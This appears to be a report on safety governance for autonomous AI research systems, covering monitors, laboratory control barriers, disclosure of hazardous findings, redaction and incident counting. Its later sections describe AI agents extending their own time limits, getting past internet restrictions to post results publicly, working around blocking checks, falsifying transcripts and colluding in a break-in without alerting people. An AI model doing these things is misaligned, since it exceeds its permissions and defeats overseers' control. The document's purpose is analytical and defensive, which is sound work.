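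A monitor that checks one call at a time can also miss a hazard that arises from several calls together. *SciTrace* (2026) adds to SafeScientist a check on whole sequences of calls, and measures how many of the dangerous sequences it finds the older monitor had missed. That measure leaves out harmless sequences, so on its own it doesn't show how often the new check would interrupt legitimate work. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that dividing a task among an agent's steps can weaken refusals, though the agents may not have been built on the models they were compared with.

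An order for materials is a natural point for screening because a physical experiment can't start without materials. The supplier knows what the customer is buying and can ask why, but it usually doesn't know what experiment the order is for or what the laboratory already has in stock. If an AI scientist places its own orders, the laboratory also loses a colleague's review of the order form.

Instrument commands are the last thing to check before an instrument acts. They contain exact quantities, temperatures and times, which a program can compare with fixed limits almost instantly. But they don't show what the experiment is for. Tang and colleagues also point out that a system can follow every procedural step correctly and still produce a toxic gas.

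A check on the output can cover the complete result, but it comes too late to prevent an accident and can only limit who learns of the result. SafeScientist's ethics reviewer revised draft papers from 120 tasks and raised their average ethics score by 44.4%. Some of that gain may come from better wording, since a revision can't change what happened in the experiment. Any dangerous detail the reviewer removes from the paper is still in the trace.

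In 2025, the middle of a run was the least protected part. Zhu and colleagues compared SafeScientist with five other research systems and found that none of the five had safeguards on discussion among agents or on tool use. One of the five, Google's AI co-scientist, did have a check on requests and an ethics review. The comparison shows only whether a safeguard existed, not how well it worked.

### How the checks add up

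Zhu and colleagues say their whole system, SafeScientist, improves safety by 35%, but that figure comes from a test with its request filter switched off. The test covered 20 biology tasks in which the systems only reviewed literature and wrote papers. SafeScientist scored 3.30 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.45 for both The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory.

With a request filter on, the score rose to 4.83 because the system refused 18 of the 20 tasks and every refusal automatically counted as a 5. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter, so there is no sign that the filter made the accepted work safer. The claim that this version maintains its scientific quality is also based on just those two papers. GPT-4o did the scoring, with instructions similar to those of SafeScientist's own ethics reviewer. This similarity probably favoured papers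 that the reviewer had already revised.

Adding another check helps less if it misses the same hazardous steps as the existing ones. Suppose one check misses 20% of hazardous steps and another misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 6% of hazardous steps get past both. If both checks are language models with similar training, they may miss the same steps, and as many as 20% could get past both. An operator can measure the combined miss rate by testing both checks on the same set of tasks.

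False alarms build up over a long run. If a monitor wrongly stops a fraction $f$ of harmless tool calls, and a run makes $n$ of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

when the errors are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 200 calls, this comes to 87%. Most harmless runs would stop at least once, and the person who has to release them would soon be tempted to approve everything. To interrupt only one harmless run in ten, the monitor could wrongly stop no more than about one call in 1,900.

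An AI scientist also tends to treat a blocked step like any other failed attempt, and may revise it and try again even without intending to evade the check. If a hazardous plan has a 10% chance of getting past a check each time, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of getting past at least once. An operator can reduce the problem by sending the run to a person after the first serious refusal, instead of returning an error message to the system.

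### What people decided in the GPT-5 experiments

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had lowered the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The target was a green fluorescent protein that laboratories often use for testing. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared them and measured how much protein each one made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. After six rounds in six months, the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one.

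Published accounts differ on the number of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures across the six rounds, tested on 580 plates, which are plastic trays with hundreds of small wells. The primary report, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for those rounds and 36,000 mixtures overall. Its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. A risk report would have to resolve these differences before giving a failure rate.

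People made most of the decisions that affected safety. They chose the goal and the protein, and supplied the DNA, which determines what protein a mixture makes. They drew up the list of ingredients and set the volumes that GPT-5 could use. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the instruments, a job the team deliberately kept from GPT-5. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, people asked it to rank them, bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list. They also loaded the materials, monitored the laboratory remotely, and improved the DNA and the cell extract partway through. From the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a paper on the best previous mixture.

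Within these limits, GPT-5 chose what went into each well, interpreted the results and decided what to try next.

A program checked every design before it reached the robots. It confirmed that the plate had the right layout, controls and repeats, that the ingredients were in stock, and that the volumes were within the allowed range. Many designs could fail, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing the part of a senior scientist, also scored the designs. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the designs it scored higher were better.

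This screening checked only whether the robots could carry out an experiment and whether it was worth doing. Neither Smith and colleagues nor OpenAI describes a check for toxicity, dangerous combinations or misuse.

The team discovered basic design flaws in two of the 480 plates only after the robots had run them. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the total was too large. The team added a rule to prevent a repeat. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein. The design made no scientific sense, even though both ingredients were permitted and in stock. This mistake wasted one plate, but the same kind of error could injure someone in a laboratory with more dangerous materials.

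The lack of a hazard check probably mattered little in this project. The protein was harmless, each reaction was only 20 microlitres, and a fixed list of ingredients is a strong screen because it excludes everything people haven't considered. But people made those choices, so the project is weak evidence about what GPT-5 would do if it could choose the DNA or order its own materials.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory methods may affect biosecurity, and says it addresses this through its Preparedness Framework, its rules on severe risks. Assessing the model can't replace checking a particular experiment.

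### Limits outside the model

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal from several Chinese universities and institutes, is meant to supply what the plate checker lacked. A command can be correctly written and still be unsafe to carry out, so *Safe-SDL* places checks between the AI and the instruments. These checks apply in the same way whatever the AI proposes.

People first define the conditions in which the laboratory may operate. The state of the laboratory, $x$, includes its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials, as well as the stage each procedure has reached. Each safety rule $i$ is a function $c_i$, and the laboratory may operate only while

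$$c_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

For a maximum temperature of 80°C, the function would be $T - 80$. Other rules can keep certain chemicals apart, bar a robot arm from certain areas, or require one step to come before another.

The AI submits a request for an operation, and the control software reserves the equipment and records the current state. The software simulates the operation on a digital copy of the laboratory and checks the outcome against the rules. The instruments act only after this check, under continuous monitoring, and the software then confirms the final state. If any stage fails, the software stops the operation, logs the failure and tries to restore the earlier state. The idea comes from databases, which can reverse an incomplete transaction. A laboratory can't unmix two liquids, so the simulation and the check have to catch most problems before the instruments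 act.

While the instruments are running, a filter corrects unsafe commands. It uses a safety margin $h$, which in the heating example is $80 - T$. If the AI's command would use up the margin too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a constant that the engineers choose. In the example, this limits the heating rate to $\gamma(80 - T)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per minute, the mixture can warm by at most 2°C per minute at 60°C, and by 0.1°C per minute at 79°C. If the AI asks for 5°C per minute at 60°C, the filter reduces it to 2°C. A slower request goes through unchanged.

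This guarantee depends on accurate sensors and a correct mathematical model of the equipment. If a reaction gives off heat that the model leaves out, the temperature could still pass the limit. The chemical rules also cover only known problems. For example, nobody would have written a rule in advance against the bad pair of starting materials in the Google and Molecule.one project.

These controls are also better at preventing accidents than misuse, because a laboratory can make a harmful product without exceeding any temperature or pressure limit. Preventing misuse requires separate rules about which materials the laboratory will accept and which products it will make, and somebody other than the AI scientist has to apply them. *Safe-SDL* reports that current models perform poorly on a test of laboratory safety. This is a good reason to put limits outside the model, but the test doesn't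 measure how many accidents those limits would prevent.

### Rented laboratories and biosecurity policy

In the GPT-5 project, the company that built the model and the company that ran the laboratory worked together. But an ordinary customer might rent a model from one company, rent laboratory time from another, and buy materials from a third. The first company would have the conversations, the second the instrument commands, and the third the orders. Unless they shared information, none of them could assess the whole project.

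Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns raised by combining capable models with remotely accessible laboratories. Their two-year plan for autonomous science now treats safety and governance as a separate area of work, which includes screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. The Californian and European rules on frontier models don't fill this gap, because they place no duties on a laboratory that carries out a customer's instructions.

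Tang and colleagues would require training and licences for the users and developers of AI scientists, and regular audits of usage logs. A laboratory could use a licence to identify its customer, but an honest, licensed customer's system can still choose a dangerous step. Auditors could catch that if they have the logs from both the model and the laboratory. Requiring the laboratory to screen each experiment seems more useful than either measure, because the laboratory can refuse to run an experiment. It would still need the customer to explain the purpose of the work and would have to protect commercial secrets.

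Policymakers have little direct evidence about the danger of autonomous research systems. Most uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous, test people working with a chatbot. Provatas and colleagues note that most biosecurity evaluations also test language models without the tools, memory and repeated planning of an agent. These results could understate the danger of an autonomous system, which does much of the work itself, or overstate it, because a person may notice an error that the system would carry through to the end. SafeScientist's tests did cover tool use, but only in simulation.

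### What to record

A risk report should list each screening point with its rule, the rule's author, and whether the run stops or continues if the check breaks down. It should give test results for hazardous and harmless tasks separately, with the number of each. It should also state whether the operator tested the checks on the complete system or only on the model.

The records from actual use need to cover refusals, false alarms and escalations (cases that a check passed to a person). Suppose an operator's system makes 10,000 tool calls over 50 runs and the monitor stops 120 of them. A chemist reviews all 120, releases 111 as false alarms and upholds the other nine stops. The report should give these figures, along with how long the reviews took and whether the runs waited for the chemist's decision. It should also describe what the system did after each refusal, including whether it retried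 any of the nine blocked calls in a slightly different form.

The operator should also check some of the calls that the monitor allowed. If the chemist examined 300 of the other 9,880 at random and found one that the monitor should have stopped, the best estimate would be about 33 missed calls, several times the number it caught. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but it would justify a larger sample. Without any check of the allowed calls, the report would contain only the monitor's successes and false alarms.

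The public version can give all these counts and the general types of hazard. It should leave out the exact rules and the wording of refused requests because they could help someone get around the filter, but external reviewers need access to both.

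## Disclosing a dangerous or safety-relevant finding

A dangerous result is harder to disclose than a count of blocked tool calls. The people who could reduce the harm need to know about the result, but an account detailed enough to help them might also help someone cause the harm.

### From the alert to a decision

Suppose an AI scientist is designing pesticides overnight, and a monitor flags its best candidates as probably very toxic to people. The run should stop before anyone discusses what the result means. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for biology. A separate agent would examine each sequence that an AI scientist sends to a remote laboratory. If the predicted toxicity were too high, the software would cancel the request and alert the institution's staff.

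An operator can let everyone on the project stop a run, since a needless stop usually wastes only a few hours. Fewer people should be able to restart it. Whoever stops the run also has to preserve the trace and limit who can open it, because by then it contains the hazardous details.

The person who judges the hazard needs to know the field and should not be someone whose project would suffer from the decision. Even large companies separate these roles only partly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether development continues, then inform the board and the trust. Staff who think the company is breaking its policy can report it anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. A university laboratory could copy this with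 little effort by naming someone in another department to hear concerns about the project leader.

No single person should decide to publish. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which one person acting alone can produce an outcome that the rest of the community doesn't want. Suppose ten people know about a finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If any of them can publish it, the chance that somebody will is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If two of them have to agree, it falls to about 9%. Requiring two people to agree doesn't help when ten laboratories make the same discovery separately, which becomes more likely if they all use similar AI scientists.

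Who should hear next depends on who can reduce the harm:

| Finding | Who can reduce the harm | Who should hear first | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software vulnerability | The software's maintainer | The maintainer, or an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | A warning by a deadline, and full details once users have had time to install the repair |
| A hazardous biological or chemical result | Often nobody directly, though suppliers and health agencies can prepare | Biosafety staff and the national authority, then those who can strengthen a defence | The general finding, perhaps without the operational details |
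| Evidence that an AI model is unsafe | The model's developer, and operators who can restrict its use | The developer, and an outside body that does not depend on it | The conclusion and the evidence, without instructions for causing the behaviour |

The legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply as well, whichever route a finding takes.

### The software route

Software security has the most developed practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, allows a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes.

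Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company discloses flaws its models find in other people's software. The deadline for publication has been 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it will be 30 days if critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

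Suppose the company reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 16 March, the company takes the matter to an outside coordinator. It aims to publish on 31 March, but a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If a patch comes out on 10 April, the company would generally wait until 10 May to publish the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

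Human work is the slow part of disclosure. In one case, three Anthropic researchers confirmed a flaw in the Firefox browser before the company reported it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far this backlog has grown. By 2 November 2026, the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that the outside firms had not checked. As far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. Patches take time, so that share should rise. But if maintainers don't get faster, more flaws will become public under the shorter deadlines before they are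 patched.

The dashboard also includes a ledger that lets outsiders check later what the company knew. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a checksum, or hash, that doesn't reveal the details. Once the company publishes those details, outsiders can compare them with the hash. The ledger shows the severity once the maintainer has received the report, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends.

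About three weeks after the ledger's launch, the security vendor VulnCheck used it to count ten findings that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed after the 90-day deadline. This doesn't prove a breach, because the policy allows exceptions, but it meant outsiders could ask about specific findings they had never seen.

### Where the comparison fails

Publishing a flaw after a set deadline assumes that somebody can repair it first. Millett considers the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. An ordinary coding error there could be handled this way, but a flaw that lets somebody obtain dangerous genetic material may take far longer to repair, or may have no repair at all. Publishing it at the deadline could then tell everyone how to get past the screening. He points out that the finder can choose whom to tell and how much.

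A fixed date is also a poor signal that a finding is safe to publish. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, discuss holding back a biological AI model while others prepare for it. They think 30 days is useful for software but is a poor measure of biological readiness. They would end the delay once a specific task is complete, such as updating a screening method or validating a diagnostic test. The same rule could apply to a single result from an AI scientist. The AI's operator would write down at the start what has to happen before publication and who decides that it has happened. Without this, a temporary delay could easily become permanent.

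Confirming the finding is another difficulty. A security firm can safely reproduce a software flaw on an isolated computer, but reproducing a biological result could mean making the hazard, which may also be a crime. Millett recommends taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard. The operator of an AI scientist therefore has to prevent it from taking the usual next step of running an experiment to confirm the result. The people judging the hazard will often have to work from predictions.

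There may be nobody obvious to tell about a dangerous finding. Trump and colleagues say biology has no settled protocol for handling a concern that a model discovers, and the relevant experts are scattered among hospitals, universities, DNA suppliers and public-health laboratories.

Evidence that an AI model is unsafe does have an obvious recipient, the developer, which can retrain the model or restrict access. But the developer may lose money if the finding becomes public, and it often holds the records needed to check the finding. A disclosure deadline limits how long the developer can delay, so it is more useful here than in biology. It works less well if people have already downloaded the model, since the developer can't fix their copies.

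### The drug-discovery case of 2022

The best-known decision about publishing a hazardous result from AI came before today's AI scientists. To prepare for an invited talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, tested whether their drug-discovery software could propose toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced thousands overnight, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

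The researchers wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list by computer or test any of the molecules. They presented the work at the conference, published a commentary in a scientific journal and briefed the White House science office. They also proposed controls on such software, including checks on users' credentials and limits on how many molecules a person could request. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that they withheld operational detail and that nobody synthesised the molecules.

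*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested three ways to handle such information: anticipate the hazard before doing the work, consider how much the result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. The company did poorly on the first, since its researchers became uneasy only after seeing the output, but it did better on the other two. Other drug developers could act on a general warning without seeing the list, which would mainly have helped someone looking for a poison.

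Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they could show a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that what looks possible in theory often fails in practice, and that regulation could be premature without better evidence. Both points seem right. The researchers showed that people could easily repurpose the software for harm, but they did not show that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted, because that would have required experiments they were right to avoid.

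### Traces and redactions

Withholding the list kept other scientists from fully checking the claim. This conflict between secrecy and verification is sharper for an AI scientist, because the files an auditor needs from a hazardous project may amount to instructions for causing harm.

The usual compromise is tiered access, in which the public receives the general finding and vetted people can see more. Tomašev and colleagues propose that trusted institutions use sensitive AI scientist systems only through monitored online services, with identity checks and user activity logs. They acknowledge that such limits concentrate power and may slow the search for countermeasures, but they doubt that openness favours defenders in biology. All of them work at Google DeepMind, which would probably be one of the companies controlling access.

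Redaction applies the same idea to a document. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said it hid text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic showed all the hidden text to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both to comment on the redactions.

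METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed how much Anthropic had redacted from the public report and why, how the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered matters such as training methods and training data filtering, and METR found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, so readers could trust that Anthropic had not silently cut other passages.

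METR did ask for one change, a summary of Anthropic's hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final version says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but it does not give the figure. METR agreed with withholding the figure, though it could not verify the figure directly. On this point, the public therefore has to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic.

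Anthropic's current policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a risk report, and allows other reasons. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly, though often in very general terms. At least 200 employees see the full text. External reviewers see nearly all of it and assess the redactions on the same four points that METR used. In the pilot, the company weighed commercial secrecy against public benefit when it explained its redactions. The current list does not require this weighing for intellectual property, so it is left mainly to external reviewers, and the policy does not always require external review.

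A risk report on an AI scientist can use a simple version of these rules. It might read: "The system proposed 14 compounds above our toxicity limit. We have withheld their structures for public safety. A toxicologist from another university has examined them and agrees with our assessment." Readers then know what is missing, why, and who has seen it.

### Who chooses what outsiders see

Under tiered access, the developer still usually chooses the reviewers and the files they receive. METR's reviews show that outsiders can partly overcome this problem.

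Comparing the public and full versions of a report reveals unmarked cuts, but not facts that the developer left out of both. METR therefore gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that the company knew of no other essential information about the model's dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to lie to hide something rather than just omit it.

In one answer, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives from people who read that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It later published information on the subject and revised parts of the report, a correction that depended on METR knowing what to ask.

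Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one such employee when it published its review. METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic also had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, although it made no changes.

In 2026, METR continued to receive text withheld from the public. It saw an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). An exercise with several companies gave participants more control over what was disclosed. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its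 private information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a company with bad results left. Participants could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

An operator could give up some of this control by committing to a list of findings before the review begins. Its monitor would send a hash to an outside archive whenever it raised a serious alert, and the reviewer would choose which entries to open. If the operator had misdescribed ten of 200 entries, a reviewer who opened 30 at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The operator could still leave out a finding that no monitor had noticed, so the reviewer should also sample runs that raised no alert. A funder or regulator could appoint the reviewer, who should be free to say publicly that the operator refused a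 request or withdrew.

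## Actions outside the assigned task

A reviewer who samples runs that raised no alert may find that the system did something nobody asked it to do. Even if the research is harmless and the results are correct, the system may have changed a setting, accessed another computer or sent something out of the laboratory.

Acting outside the assigned task usually requires a goal that rewards results, an obstacle, and permissions wider than the task needs. Suppose an AI scientist has to beat a published score, and the computer stops every experiment after two hours. The system tries a smaller model, then a faster one, and then whatever else it can change. If it has permission to edit the time limit, editing it is one more way to make the experiment finish. A student in the same position would probably guess that somebody had set the limit on purpose, and would ask before changing it.

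METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. Research consists largely of hard tasks, so an operator can do little about the obstacles its agents face, but it has a lot of control over their permissions.

### The time limit of 2024

The best-known early case is the original AI Scientist. In 2024 tests, some of its experiments exceeded the developers' time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up its code. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person had to intervene. In a third, it saved so many copies of its work that they filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The developers reported these incidents in their paper and acknowledged that they had built the system with minimal sandboxing, meaning few barriers between its code and the rest of the computer. The harm they described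 was wasted computing and staff time.

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the system "went off the rails". Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, told the site that the prompts had never mentioned the two-hour limit, that the attempts to extend it had failed, and that the system was only trying to fix problems it ran into. His explanation is a good answer to the charge of disobedience, since the system had no instruction to disobey, but a weaker answer to concerns about safety. A cap on storage would have prevented the terabyte of files regardless of what the prompts said, and the developers went on to recommend storage limits, isolated containers and restricted internet access.

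### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the contest's instructions are to submit through GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its result publicly.

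The conflicting instructions are a partial excuse, because a person might also have been unsure which ones to follow. But an hour of running into barriers should have made that clear.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during an evaluation by another company, Prime Intellect. The leaked result therefore helped a competitor's model in a test. Nobody was hurt, and the idea was good, but if the submission had contained a hazardous protocol, OpenAI would have closed it too late to keep other entrants from reading it.

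The same post describes a run in which the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and worked around a check that had blocked it. It told the user that it was doing so. Such disclosure helps only if someone reads it, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, highlights a case in which the progress display looked healthy and nobody opened the agents' notebook for three days.

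OpenAI paused access to its model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. The low rating makes sense only for what happened, and an incident entry should also rate what could have happened.

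### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The next day, it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible. A report of no incidents applies only to the setting that was checked, so both of OpenAI's statements could be true. The first concerned the restored internal access, while the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation.

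Although the attack wasn't scientific research, outsiders investigated it in unusual detail, and their account differs from the company's. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and quoted OpenAI's explanation that they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a different motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got each answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

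Many of the agents involved had also received tasks that were accidentally impossible. If those tasks caused their behaviour, the operator needs to find the broken tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report one. OpenAI could have solved the problem by moving the answers somewhere safer only if the agents had just been looking for answers. An AI scientist can easily get an impossible task too, such as analysing an empty data file.

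The outside investigation also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that at most six considered alerting a person, and none did. This matters for any plan to have the agents in an AI scientist monitor each other.

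OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's, and drew partly on the outside findings. By then its account had become much more critical. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security and traced the behaviour to May.

#### What the investigators could see

Three people did the outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the two days originally planned. The extra time mattered because they learned only on their third visit that a name they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was that of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

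OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where the report said otherwise. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

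The public therefore has two accounts of the agents' motives, but only OpenAI's account of the break-in at the company. NPR also reports that a separate group of agents, which researchers believe came from OpenAI, used a German website as a message board starting in May. The researchers say OpenAI appeared to know about this and never disclosed it.

METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine what drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions produced it, and would ideally be independent of the company.

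### What an incident entry needs

Even a fairly candid account can leave out a lot. OpenAI's post on the GitHub case gives the conflicting instructions and the consequences clearly, but other parts are thin:

| Part of the entry | What OpenAI published | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | The sandbox was meant to block outside access | The accounts and passwords within the model's reach |
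| Time to detection | OpenAI closed the submission "quickly" | The number of minutes or days, and who noticed |
| Time to disclosure | The post is dated 20 July 2026 | The date of the incident |
| Number of runs examined | A "small set" of situations replayed | How many runs took place, and how many people checked |
| Changes made | New tests, more training, a monitor and a better view for users | The share of unwanted actions caught before and after |

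Permissions come first because they show what the worst outcome could have been, and often what to fix. Excessive permissions are worth an entry even if no agent uses them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

The time to detection depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and more than two months after the first signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists an outage that agents caused in early July. An entry should therefore date the first sign, the first harm and the moment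 a person noticed, and name who noticed. If the victim discovers an attack before the operator does, the operator's monitoring has failed, even if everyone acts quickly afterwards.

Disclosure needs two dates, one for telling the people affected and one for telling the public. An operator can't rely on statutes for this, since NPR reports that the OpenAI incidents fell below California's reporting threshold.

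A risk report needs to describe the changes in enough detail for a later reader to check them. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in its own cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured security exercise with no permitted solution. The next risk report can give the results of that exercise, but a reader would have no way to check a promise to "strengthen monitoring".

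### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

A count of incidents, like a report of no fabrication, means little without the number of runs examined. The number of incidents on a public list is roughly

$$K = N \times r \times d \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $r$ is the share of runs with an incident, $d$ is the share of those incidents that somebody detects, and $s$ is the share of detected incidents that somebody makes public.

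Suppose two laboratories each do 10,000 runs. At the first, 100 runs go wrong, and staff notice 10 of these incidents and publish three. At the second, five runs go wrong, and staff notice four and publish three. Both publish the same number of incidents, although the first laboratory's system misbehaves 20 times as often. If the first laboratory then bought a better monitor, its list would grow and it would look like the more dangerous of the two, but only because its staff were noticing more incidents.

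Detection is uneven even within one company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's automatic monitors check all of some kinds of internal use but only 25%, 5% or less of others, and people review about 50 runs a week. A second filter removes most false alarms, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

Public lists also differ in what they count. METR drew its list from public documents, private reports by companies and cheating in its own tests, so a company that shares more with METR adds more to the list. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that logged news of a risk report as an "incident or hazard" in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Deliberate searches for failures tend to overstate how often they occur, whereas poor monitoring understates it. Anthropic advises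 caution about its frequency estimates from such a search, because researchers had tailored the scenarios to bring out failures in particular models.

A total number of runs is useful only if readers know what it includes. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, or about one in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Mowshowitz assumes that all 141,006 runs had unintended internet access. If only 1,000 did, the rate among runs where a break-in was possible would be 0.3%, about 140 times the overall rate.

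Counting agents instead of incidents can change the estimated rate as much as changing the total can. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, but about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. If OpenAI had launched 20,000, that would be 3.5% of them. That figure wouldn't predict what a single agent would do alone, because these agents recruited each other. The rate would probably be much higher among agents with impossible tasks.

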